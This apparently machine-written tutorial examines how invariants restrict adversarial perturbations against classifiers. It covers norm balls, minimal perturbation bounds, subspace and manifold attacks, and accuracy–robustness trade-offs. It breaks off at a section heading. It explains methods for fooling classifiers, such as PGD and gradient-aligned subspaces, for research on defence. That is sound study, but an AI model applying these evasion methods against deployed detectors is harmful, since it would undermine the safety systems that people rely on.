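# How invariants limit an attacker's perturbations and when this makes a classifier more robust

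## What does it mean to hold an attacker to an invariant?

A classifier is a computer program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit" for a photograph of a road sign, or "benign" or "malicious" for a record of network traffic. Most modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, and they can be very accurate on ordinary inputs yet fail on inputs that someone has altered to fool them. Researchers who study such attacks usually look for the smallest alteration that causes an error. An invariant adds the condition that the altered input must also share some property with the original or obey some rule. For example, an altered stop sign might still have to have eight sides. Invariants appeal to defenders because they leave an attacker fewer possible alterations than a limit on size alone.

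### The attacker's problem

*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier as a function that gives an input x a probability for every label. The prediction, written C(x), is the label with the highest probability. An attacker adds a change δ, called a perturbation, to the input and submits x̃ = x + δ instead of x. If the classifier predicts a wrong label for x̃, then x̃ is an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as an evasion attack, as distinct from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. A targeted attacker wants one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label.

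Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm, and the result depends on which norm they choose. Suppose an attacker brightens one pixel of an image by 3 units and another by 4, and changes nothing else. The ℓ0 distance is the number of changed features (a feature is one number in the input), which is 2. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the changes, 7. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change, 4. As *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains, an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel, as long as no pixel changes by much.

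All inputs within a fixed distance ε of x form a norm ball around x. The ball usually stands in for the set of changes that a person would miss, and choosing its radius takes human judgement. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election-security experts looked at altered images and decided by majority vote which levels of noise escaped notice. They settled on 16/255 under ℓ∞ (16 of the 255 steps between black and white) and a distance of 2 under ℓ2. The ℓ∞ ball remains the default. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), which concerns models that turn images and written instructions into actions, calls the ℓ∞-bounded attack "the field-standard threat model".

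A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. What the attacker can change determines the admissible set, which contains every altered input the attacker is allowed or able to produce from a given original. Researchers often assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model and its defences completely. NIST acknowledges that this assumption is very strong but defends it as a way to test against worst-case adversaries. The assumption also covers adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs against the whole defended system, including any checks it performs.

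The untargeted attacker's problem is then short:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), with x + δ in the admissible set.

For an input that the classifier gets right, the size of the solution is the minimal successful perturbation. Many experimenters instead fix a radius ε and report robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack that the threat model allows. The two measures agree, since a correctly classified input is still classified correctly at radius ε exactly when its minimal successful perturbation is larger than ε. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Experimenters therefore run attack programs that find some successful change, perhaps not the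 smallest, which gives an upper bound on the minimal successful perturbation. A proof can supply a lower bound called a certified radius, a distance within which no change can alter the prediction.

### What distance leaves out

The distance between two images' pixel values is a poor measure of whether they show the same thing. Hardly anybody would notice if a photograph were shifted sideways by one pixel, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images this shift is a large perturbation under any of the usual norms.

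Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, showed the opposite fault in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He looked for the closest pairs of digits with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many of them resemble 7s. The closest pair was a 4 and a 9 under ℓ2, and a 7 and a 9 under ℓ1. The digits in such pairs were closer to each other than a digit was to a noisy copy of itself. Goodfellow's remedy was to use ℓ∞, under which the 7 and the 9 are far apart because at least one pixel differs by 0.996 on a scale from 0 to 1. That helps with these digits, but ℓ∞ still only measures pixel values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, makes the general point that the norm ball is "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

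Outside images, the ball also includes inputs that cannot exist. NIST reports that attacks from continuous domains such as images produced infeasible examples when researchers applied them to network data, which must respect the rules of the application. The ball also excludes some practical alterations. In *Robustness Against Relational Adversary*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020) describe a malware author who implements the same function with different system calls, which drastically changes the program's features while it does the same damage.

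So the ball gives the attacker too much room in some directions and too little in others. An invariant can fix only the first problem, because it can remove inputs from the attacker's set but not add them.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also drew their 2019 proposal from the computer-security principle of "work factor", which Saltzer and Schroeder discussed in 1975. The principle is to compare the effort needed to defeat a protection with the likely attacker's resources. A four-letter password is a fair barrier to a person who types one guess every five seconds, since trying all 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities would take more than three weeks without a break. It is almost no barrier to a machine that makes a million guesses a second, which would need less than half a second. By this reasoning, an attacker who must keep a stop sign octagonal has a harder job than one who need not, and the extra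 rule can never reduce the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier.

However, the number of possible passwords measures an attacker's effort only if guessing is the only way in. Perturbation size likewise measures effort only if the attacker has no other way to fool the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues observe that subtly altering a stop sign takes effort and expertise, whereas anybody can knock the sign over, and the classifier will then miss it every time.

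### An invariant as a set of pairs

Chandrasekaran and colleagues define an invariant as a relation I ⊆ X × X, where X is the set of all possible inputs. The pair (x, x̃) belongs to I when the altered input x̃ respects the rule for the original x. Let T(x) be the set of inputs the attacker could make from x without the rule, for example by adding noise within a norm ball, rotating the image or pasting a patch on it. The admissible set under the invariant contains every x̃ in T(x) for which (x, x̃) ∈ I.

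The rule can take several forms:

- **A preserved function.** If S(x) is the shape of the sign in image x, the pair belongs to I exactly when S(x) = S(x̃).
- **Frozen features.** The attacker may change any feature except the first k, so x̃ᵢ = xᵢ for i = 1, …, k.
- **The same label group.** A label group is a set of labels that share a property, such as all circular road signs. The condition is C\*(x) ≡ C\*(x̃), where C\* is the true label (not the predicted one) and ≡ means "in the same group as".

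Freezing features and the label-group rule both require the attacker to preserve the value of a function S. For frozen features, S returns the first k numbers of the input, and for the label-group rule it returns the group. S divides the inputs into sets, one for each of its values, and the attacker cannot leave the original input's set no matter how many changes they make in a row. A distance limit ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ε is looser, because two steps of length ε can move an input 2ε from where it began. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also use a rule of this looser kind in a theoretical example, where the attacker may flip at most one of the first three bits of the input. Those three bits start out equal, so one flip leaves their majority unchanged, but two would change it.

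The label-group rule restricts what the attacker may submit but doesn't limit the classifier's answers. For example, an attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign obeys the rule because the sign is still octagonal, yet an ordinary classifier can label it "speed limit". The rule prevents that error only if the classifier must also choose a label from the octagonal group, as in the 2019 road-sign system.

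For tabular data, where each input is a row of named quantities, researchers often write the rule as an inequality. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) collects all the constraints into g(x + δ) ≤ b, where δ is the change to the input x, g computes one number per constraint, and b lists the limits. The attacker seeks the δ with the smallest ℓ2 norm that satisfies this inequality and makes the classifier err. Because g only has to be differentiable, the constraints can bound single features as well as sums and ratios of several.

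Suppose a loan application lists a debt of $20,000, an income of $40,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.5. The rule that the ratio must equal the debt divided by the income is an equation, which we can write as two inequalities, one in each direction. An attacker who changes only the ratio, to 0.3, produces an inconsistent row. To obey the rule without changing the income, the attacker must also lower the debt to $12,000, which makes the total change larger.

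### Rules that need the original and rules that do not

The inequality g(x̃) ≤ b does not depend on x. It is a validity constraint, an invariant that can be tested on the altered input alone. For example, TCP and UDP are two protocols for sending data over the internet. TCP uses flags to open and close connections, while UDP has no such flags. A record of a UDP flow with TCP flags therefore describes traffic that cannot occur, whatever the record contained before the attack. The definition by pairs still covers this case, with I as the set of all pairs whose second member passes the test.

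The requirement that a stop sign keep its octagonal shape is a relational invariant, meaning that it compares the altered input x̃ with the original x. Road signs can be circular, so a circular shape is evidence of tampering only if the original sign had eight sides. A deployed classifier receives x̃ but not x. A defender can therefore test a validity constraint using x̃ alone, but needs further evidence about x to test a relational invariant.

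Real threat models combine validity constraints with relational ones. In *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026), an attack on images must keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, which is a validity constraint. It must also meet two relational constraints: the change at each coordinate must stay under that coordinate's cap, and the average change over all coordinates must be at most 4/255.

Rules with similar wording can also differ in kind. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish an attacker whose altered picture must still show the same person from one whose picture can show any cat. Unlike the first attacker, the second has no original to preserve and may create a picture from scratch, as long as it shows a cat. Spammers differ in the same way, since one may need a particular message to reach its readers while another only needs to get some advertisement past the filter.

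### A property the attacker keeps and a transformation the model ignores

Machine-learning researchers also describe models as invariant. A model is invariant to rotation if rotating the input leaves the output unchanged, so that C(x̃) = C(x) for every rotated copy x̃ of x. This is a property of the classifier, whereas the attacker's invariant restricts the inputs the attacker may submit.

Suppose an attacker may rotate an image of a handwritten 6 but must preserve the digit that a person reads in it. A 20-degree tilt is allowed, but a half turn is not, because a person would then read the digit as a 9. This rule restricts the attacker but does not improve the classifier, which may still misclassify the tilted 6.

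Now remove the rule and suppose instead that the model ignores every rotation. The attacker gains nothing by tilting the 6, but the model must also give an upside-down 6 the same label as an upright one, so it cannot tell a 6 from a 9. If the ten digits are equally common and every 9 is some 6 turned upside down, the model is right at most 90 per cent of the time, because it must get either the 6s or the 9s wrong.

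Wang and colleagues treat the general case. They describe the attacker by a logical relation, which lists the transformations the attacker may apply any number of times, such as shifting an image's hue while leaving its saturation and brightness unchanged. Linking each input to every input that one transformation can turn it into forms clusters. A classifier is robust on a whole cluster exactly when it gives every member the same label. A classifier that gives every input the same label is therefore perfectly robust. But a robust classifier loses accuracy on any cluster that contains inputs with different true labels, such as the cluster of rotated 6s and 9s.

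Wang and colleagues also prove that, if the model must treat each cluster as a single input, permitting another transformation can never raise the best achievable accuracy and will lower it when the transformation joins two clusters whose most likely labels differ. An invariant on the attacker can undo such a join. For example, if every step must preserve the digit that a person reads, no chain of small tilts leads from a 6 to a 9, so a model can ignore the tilts still allowed without confusing the two.

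## Why does the smallest successful change grow, and by how much?

The case for invariants rests on a short inequality. Take a fixed classifier C, an input x and a measure of distance. As before, T(x) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker could make without the rule, and I is the invariant. Let μ(T) be the distance from x to the nearest input in T(x) that C labels differently from x. Let μ(T ∩ I) be the same distance when the attacker may use only inputs that also obey I. Then

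μ(T ∩ I) ≥ μ(T).

This is true because any altered input that fools the classifier and obeys the rule also belongs to T(x), so its distance from x is at least μ(T). That includes the nearest such input, so μ(T ∩ I) ≥ μ(T). If the rule leaves no input that fools the classifier, we set μ(T ∩ I) = ∞, and the inequality still holds. The proof assumes that the classifier stays the same, so it does not apply when a defender changes the classifier to enforce the rule.

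In *Enhancing ML Robustness Using Physical-World Constraints*, an early version of their proposal, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) give the inequality for any invariant that shrinks the attacker's set. They conclude that the attacker's perturbations end up farther from the original input. This conclusion is too strong, because the invariant may remove only inputs that were farther away than the attacker's best choice.

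### When a rule changes nothing

The distance grows only if all the nearest fooling inputs break the rule. If even one obeys it, the attacker can use that one, and μ(T ∩ I) = μ(T). For digital inputs such as images, which have finitely many possible values, banning all the nearest fooling inputs always increases the distance. With real-valued features, a rule could ban a single nearest point but allow others arbitrarily close to it, and the distance would not grow.

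Two rules that don't increase the smallest successful change separately can still block an attack together. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of two features by 4 and adds the results, and the attacker must lower this score by 8. The attacker can lower the first feature by 2, the second by 2, or each by 1, and all three changes have an ℓ1 size of 2. A rule that freezes only one feature leaves the smallest successful change at 2, because the attacker can lower the other feature instead. Freezing both makes the attack impossible, so a defender who tests the rules one at a time would discard two rules that work together.

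The inequality lets testers apply some results for one attacker to the other. A certified radius for the unrestricted attacker also holds against the restricted one, because the restricted attacker's smallest successful change is never smaller than the unrestricted attacker's. A successful attack that obeys the rule is also available to the unrestricted attacker. But a proof that covers only inputs obeying the rule does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who ignores it.

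### A linear classifier with two features

A linear classifier is the easiest case for seeing how much the distance grows. Suppose the classifier computes the score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, where b is a constant, and predicts one label when the score is positive and another when it is negative. The input x has a score of 10. We count a score of exactly zero as a successful attack.

A change δ = (δ₁, δ₂) alters the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, which must equal −10. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this sum is never more than 5‖δ‖, where 5 = √(3² + 4²) is the length of the weight vector (3, 4). So ‖δ‖ must be at least 10/5 = 2 under ℓ2. The attacker achieves this by moving directly against the weights. Restricting the attacker to a single direction has very different effects depending on the direction:

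| Changes the rule allows | Smallest successful change | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (−1.2, −1.6) | 2 |
| First feature only | (−3.33, 0) | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 |
| Second feature only | (0, −2.5) | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| The same change to both features | (−1.43, −1.43) | 2.02 |
| Only along (3, 4) | (−1.2, −1.6) | 2 |
| Only along (4, −3) | None | ∞ |

Every row after the first removes one of the attacker's two dimensions, but the effect ranges from no growth in the smallest successful change to complete protection. The direction (4, −3) is useless to the attacker because it is at right angles to the weights. A change of t(4, −3) adds 12t to the score through the first feature and subtracts 12t through the second, leaving the score unchanged.

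A rule can also raise the distance without removing a dimension. Suppose the second feature cannot be negative and its value is 1. The attacker wants to lower it by 1.6 but can lower it only by 1. The smallest successful change that obeys the rule is then (−2, −1), with a size of √5 ≈ 2.24. If the feature had started at 5, the rule would not have increased the distance.

### The general formula

Let w be the weight vector of a linear classifier and V the set of changes that the rule allows. Suppose V is a subspace, so any sum or multiple of allowed changes is also allowed. Let P be the orthogonal projection onto V, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in V and discards the part perpendicular to V.

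For an allowed change δ, the discarded part of w has no effect on the score, so w·δ = (Pw)·δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument then gives

μ = |f(x)| / ‖Pw‖,

and the attacker reaches this distance with δ = −f(x)Pw / ‖Pw‖². If Pw = 0, no allowed change affects the score and the distance is infinite. Without the rule the distance is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. The rule therefore multiplies it by ‖w‖ / ‖Pw‖, which equals 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weight vector and V. Freezing the second feature in the example makes cos θ = 3/5 and the factor 5/3. The factor grows slowly at first: it takes an angle of 60 degrees to double the distance and about 84 degrees to multiply it by ten.

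Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derive the formula for linear classifiers with any number of labels. For each rival label, they replace f(x) with the gap between the two labels' scores and w with the difference between their weights. An untargeted attacker chooses the nearest rival, and a rule may change which rival that is. Suppose a second rival in the example has a gap of 12.5 and a weight difference of (5, 0), so its distance is 2.5. Freezing the second feature increases the first rival's distance from 2 to 3.33, while the second's stays at 2.5. The attacker switches to the second rival, so the smallest successful change grows only from 2 to 2.5.

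The growth also depends on how distance is measured. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) extends the formula to other norms. Without the rule, an attacker under ℓ∞ can change both features by the full amount, so the weights' sizes add up and the distance is 10/(3 + 4) ≈ 1.43. Under ℓ1, the attacker does best by changing only the feature with the larger weight, and the distance is 10/4 = 2.5. If the rule freezes the second feature, the distance is 3.33 under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ alike. The rule therefore multiplies the distance by 1.33 under ℓ1, 1.67 under ℓ2 and 2.33 under ℓ∞.

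### Random directions in many dimensions

Real inputs have far more than two features. A 32 by 32 colour image, with three values per pixel, has d = 3072 features. Suppose the rule confines the attacker to a random subspace of m dimensions.

The growth depends only on the angle between the weight vector and the subspace. We can therefore fix the subspace as the first m coordinates and let the weight vector point in a random direction instead. If the vector has length 1, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The first m squares add up to m/d on average, so ‖Pw‖ is about √(m/d) times ‖w‖, and the ℓ2 distance grows by a factor of about √(d/m).

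With d = 3072, the factor is 2 for m = 768 and 8 for m = 48. A random rule must therefore remove three quarters of the attacker's dimensions to double the distance, and more than 98 per cent of them to multiply it by eight. Fawzi and colleagues also bound how much the factor can differ from this estimate. For a linear classifier with two labels, their bounds are 1.88 to 2.14 for m = 768 and 6.3 to 11.1 for m = 48, each with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

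The case m = 1 explains why random noise seldom fools a classifier that a deliberate attacker fools easily. Noise moves the input along a single random line, where the boundary is typically about √d times as far away as its nearest point, or 55 times for these images. This distance shrinks quickly as m rises. When the attacker can use one dimension in a hundred, the boundary is only 10 times as far away as its nearest point, and Fawzi and colleagues point out that a perturbation ten times the minimum may still be too small to see.

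### Curved boundaries and real networks

A neural network's decision boundary, the surface where its prediction changes, is curved, and the curvature can make the growth larger or smaller. Suppose the wrong label occupies a ball of radius 1 whose nearest point is 1 away from x. A line from x just over 30 degrees off the direct route misses the ball, but it would reach a flat boundary only about 15 per cent farther away than the direct route does. Now suppose the correct label occupies a ball of radius 5, with x inside it and 1 away from its edge. Every line through x leaves this ball within 3 units of x, even a line at right angles to the direct route, which would never reach a flat boundary.

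Fawzi and colleagues prove that the √(d/m) rule still holds approximately if the boundary is flat enough. At each point of the boundary between two labels, they fit the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius among all these balls. For large m, the theorem requires κ times the unrestricted distance to be at most about 0.2m/d for every label near enough to affect the result. The smallest successful change then grows, with high probability, by a factor between roughly 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m).

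With one dimension in 64, this condition requires the balls to have a radius at least 320 times the distance from x to the boundary. It becomes stricter as m falls because a more confined attacker travels farther before crossing the boundary, so the boundary has to stay flat over a longer stretch.

Fawzi and colleagues then measured the growth on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each network and a new random subspace for every image. Besides the digits of MNIST, they used CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which contains larger photographs of many kinds of object. The mean growth factors were close to the prediction:

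| Share of dimensions allowed (m/d) | Predicted | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/64 | 8 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

Individual images varied more than these averages suggest. At m/d = 1/100, the standard deviation for the MNIST network was about a third of the predicted factor, compared with 6 to 8 per cent for the two ImageNet networks. Fawzi and colleagues could not easily estimate κ in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of several labels met. The agreement in the table is therefore indirect evidence that the networks meet the curvature condition.

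### Directions that suit the attacker

Real rules do not leave the attacker a random set of directions, so the number of dimensions they leave is a poor guide to how much they help the defender. A defender gains most from freezing the features the classifier relies on most. For example, if a linear classifier has one feature with a weight of 10 and 99 with a weight of 1, freezing the heavy feature raises the ℓ2 size of the smallest successful change by 42 per cent, about as much as the 41 per cent gained by freezing all the others.

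An attacker who can choose the subspace can use the same reasoning. Against a linear classifier, one dimension is enough if it is the direction of the weights, because the smallest successful change then does not grow. For a neural network, the corresponding direction is the gradient, along which the score changes fastest. The gradient differs from input to input, so the attacker looks for a few directions that line up with the gradients of many inputs.

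Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, show how to find low-dimensional subspaces that align well with the gradients at most inputs. They measure alignment by scaling the gradient to length 1 and taking the length of its projection onto the subspace. A random subspace of k dimensions has an alignment of about √(k/d), which is 1/8 for 48 dimensions out of 3072. To do better, the attacker computes the gradient directions at many inputs and takes the k leading eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, which are the directions in which the gradients vary most. Let s be the sum of the k largest eigenvalues, which is at most 1. They prove that, for any α below √s, the alignment is at least α for all but at most a fraction (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of inputs.

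If s = 0.9, the alignment is at least 1/2 for at least 87 per cent of inputs. Near a flat boundary, an alignment of 1/2 at most doubles the distance, compared with a factor of about 8 for the random subspace. The more the gradients have in common, the smaller k can be. Dohmatob and colleagues checked this on networks including one trained to tell handwritten 0s from 8s. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and when they moved separate test images along its eigenvector, the share that fooled the network rose rapidly with the size of the move.

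Even when a rule forces the attacker to write words on the picture, the smallest successful change can be too faint to see. Fawzi and colleagues allowed only changes that combined shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". This left about one dimension in 228, for which the random estimate predicts 15-fold growth. The smallest successful change made the network label the image "Pineapple", but Fawzi and colleagues judged the altered image indistinguishable from the original.

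### Attacks confined to realistic data

A natural rule for images is that the altered image must still look like real data. Researchers often assume that real images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of possible pixel values. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether ordinary attacks stay on this manifold.

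One study built a data set of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. Because the researchers knew exactly how to draw every genuine letter, they could search for the one closest to an altered image. The closest was almost always the original letter. The attack had therefore left the manifold of genuine letters at nearly a right angle, since a change along the manifold would have ended up closer to some other genuine letter.

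Stutz and colleagues explain this by noting that training reduces the loss, a measure of the classifier's error, to nearly zero on real data. The loss then hardly changes along the manifold, so its gradient points away from the manifold. In the formula for the linear case, this corresponds to a Pw close to zero when P projects onto the manifold's directions. The formula would then predict that the smallest successful change grows enormously for an attacker who must stay on the manifold.

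Attacks on the manifold do exist. Stutz and colleagues found them by altering the quantities that generate an image, such as the rotation of a letter, instead of its pixels. The true manifold is unknown for handwritten characters, clothing and faces, so they trained generative models to approximate it. The successful changes were recognisable edits, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. They were "significantly harder to obtain" than ordinary attacks and usually changed the image more, as the inequality predicts. The experiments do not give a growth factor, because the limit of 0.3 applied to pixel values in ordinary attacks and to the generating quantities in attacks on the manifold.

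Stutz and colleagues also trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the error on new images fell with more training data, attacks on the manifold succeeded less often, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that an attack on the manifold is essentially a search for generalisation errors, which are ordinary mistakes on realistic inputs. An attacker who must stay realistic can therefore still succeed wherever the classifier makes such mistakes. The evidence is weaker for faces, where the generative models were poor and many of the supposedly realistic images did not look real.

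Godfrey and colleagues cite a similar finding by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), whose attacks also tended to leave the manifold at right angles. Classifiers became more vulnerable as the number of dimensions off the manifold rose. A realism rule should therefore help most where real data fill only a small part of the input space.

### From distance to robust accuracy

Increasing the distance protects an input only if the attacker's budget, the largest change they can make, falls between the old distance and the new one. In the two-feature example, freezing the second feature raises the distance from 2 to 3.33, which stops an attacker with a budget of 3. An attacker with a budget of 1 would have failed anyway, and one with a budget of 4 still succeeds.

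For a whole data set, the rule raises robust accuracy at budget ε by the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and for which μ(T) ≤ ε < μ(T ∩ I). Suppose five correctly classified inputs have distances of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the rule multiplies each by 5/3. At a budget of 3, robust accuracy rises from 20 to 60 per cent. At a budget of 0.4 it is 100 per cent with or without the rule, and at 12 it is zero either way. The average distance can be misleading, because one input with no remaining attack makes it infinite even though the other four can still be attacked.

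If a rule multiplies every distance by the same factor c, robust accuracy at budget ε with the rule equals robust accuracy at ε/c without it. Godfrey and colleagues found this pattern for random subspaces. They attacked networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input in a direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the norm ball. The attack's success plotted against the budget gave a different curve for each m, but the curves nearly coincided once they multiplied the budget by √(m/d) for ℓ2 or by m/d for ℓ∞.

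Random restrictions hinder the attacker more under ℓ∞, the field's default norm, than under ℓ2. An attacker who controls a random quarter of the pixel values needs about four times the budget under ℓ∞ and twice the budget under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞ the attacker can change every pixel value by the full budget, so losing three quarters of the values removes about three quarters of the effect. The simple relation was somewhat less accurate under ℓ1, where the attacker concentrates on the few most sensitive values.

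Despite this larger factor, the attack's success fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10 per cent of the input's dimensions. The gap condition explains how this can happen. If a change a tenth the size of the budget already fools the network, the smallest successful change can grow tenfold and still fit within the budget. Godfrey and colleagues also acknowledge that well-chosen subspaces probably give the attacker a higher success rate than their random ones.

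### How a weak attack exaggerates the growth

An attack program gives only an upper bound on the smallest successful change. If it searches poorly under the rule, it finds only large changes or none at all, and the rule appears to protect more than it does. Godfrey and colleagues ran into this problem when PGD, with some standard step sizes, never reached the edge of the norm ball and so used less than the stated budget. They had to adjust the step size to the norm and the number of dimensions before they could compare subspaces fairly.

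A poor search can also make a restriction seem to help the attacker, which would contradict the inequality. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) describes qFool, which estimates the direction to the boundary by submitting noisy copies of an input to the classifier. With a limited number of queries, it finds smaller perturbations in a well-chosen subspace than in the full space, because the same number of noise samples covers fewer dimensions more thoroughly. The true minimum in the full space is still no larger than the minimum in the subspace, but qFool doesn't find it within the query limit.

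Nishad and colleagues attacked a classifier of loan applications with an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 and counted an attack as successful only if the altered application obeyed the data set's constraints. PGD, which ignores the constraints during its search, never succeeded. Their own attack, which includes the constraints in the search, succeeded on 45.2 per cent of applications. MoEvA2, an older attack that also takes the constraints into account, reached 69.4 per cent when given a longer search. Testing with PGD alone would have suggested that the constraints protected every application, when they protected at most about 31 per cent.

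## Can an invariant remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness?

Classifiers trained to withstand attacks often do worse on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 photographs, with an attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. An ordinary network had a natural accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) of 92.2 per cent and a robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) of zero. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack program has altered, raised robust accuracy to 41.9 per cent but lowered natural accuracy to 79.6 per cent. When training images were scarce, however, adversarial training raised natural accuracy, especially on MNIST. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet and found that the more accurate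 ones were generally easier to fool.

These experiments don't show whether the loss comes from imperfect training methods or from the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues therefore devised an artificial task in which every highly accurate classifier is easy to fool. In 2019 Chandrasekaran and colleagues argued that an invariant removes the conflict, both in that task and in one from cryptography where the obstacle is computing time.

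### One dependable feature and many weak ones

Each input in the artificial task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small and positive.

Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2 per cent of the time, but averaging the weak features cancels most of the randomness. The sign of their average matches the label with probability Φ(√d η), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Here √d η = 3, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87 per cent of the time.

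An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. Their average is then wrong 99.87 per cent of the time. The first feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this sign has natural and robust accuracies of p.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can combine the advantages of both kinds of feature. If its natural accuracy is at least 1 − γ, its robust accuracy is at most

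pγ / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95, this limit is 19γ. A classifier with 99 per cent natural accuracy therefore has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent natural accuracy has at most 76 per cent. At 95 per cent natural accuracy, the limit is also 95 per cent, which the classifier based on the first feature reaches.

We can derive the 19 by counting. Among 1,000 unaltered inputs, the first feature is wrong in about 50, and in those it conflicts with the weak features. The attack makes every input's weak features look like those of the opposite label, so among 1,000 attacked inputs, the first feature is right but conflicts with the weak features in about 950. The classifier cannot distinguish conflicts that arise by chance from those caused by the attack. If it follows the first feature in a fifth of all conflicts, it gets 190 attacked inputs right and 10 unaltered inputs wrong,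 which is 19 per cent robust accuracy and 99 per cent natural accuracy. It could also try to get the other 50 attacked inputs right, but each of those would add far more errors on unaltered inputs than each of the 190 does.

More training data would not remove the trade-off, because the bound holds even for a classifier designed with full knowledge of the probabilities. The training method does affect where a classifier falls on this trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, natural accuracy above 99 per cent and robust accuracy below 1 per cent. With adversarial training, the same kind of classifier ignores the weak features, and its natural and robust accuracy both equal p.

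The theorem concerns a task designed to contain the conflict, so it shows that the conflict is possible but not that it occurs with photographs. Tsipras and colleagues wrote in their conference abstract that an inherent tension "exists" between accuracy and robustness, but changed this to "may exist" in a later version.

### Freezing some of the weak features

Chandrasekaran and colleagues keep the task but forbid the attacker to change k of the weak features. They still call this the same ℓ∞-bounded attacker, although it can no longer reach every feature. The sign of the frozen features' average matches the label with probability

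p′ = Φ(√k η).

(The paper prints Φ⁻¹, the inverse function, by mistake.) This probability exceeds 0.99 once k ≥ 9/η², because √k η is then at least 3. A classifier that outputs this sign has natural and robust accuracy both equal to p′, since the attacker cannot change anything the classifier uses.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, however, 9/η² is 10,000, so the rule would have to freeze every weak feature. That condition is stricter than necessary, because about 6,000 frozen features are enough for 99 per cent accuracy. With p = 0.95, a classifier that also uses the sign of the first feature and weighs the two kinds of evidence correctly still needs about 4,000 frozen features, or two fifths of the total.

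The classifier's designer also has to know which features the rule freezes, so that the classifier can ignore the rest. Suppose the rule freezes 6,000 weak features but the classifier still averages all 10,000. After the attack, 6,000 features favour the correct class and 4,000 favour the wrong one, and the average is right only 73 per cent of the time. That is far better than the 0.13 per cent without the rule, but a classifier that averages only the 6,000 frozen features is right 99 per cent of the time against the same attacker. Ignoring the other 4,000 lowers natural accuracy slightly, from 99.87 to 99 per cent.

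Chandrasekaran and colleagues also simulated the task with d = 200 and several values of η up to 1. Natural accuracy was always close to 100 per cent. They report that, even for small η, robust accuracy exceeded 90 per cent when k was much smaller than d. By the formula, 90 per cent robust accuracy requires 2 frozen features at η = 1, 7 at η = 0.5 and 42 at η = 0.2, so the result depends heavily on how weak the features are. Once η reaches 0.5, the attacker's budget of 2η is at least 1, so the attacker can also make the first feature useless by reducing it to zero.

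### What happens to the bound

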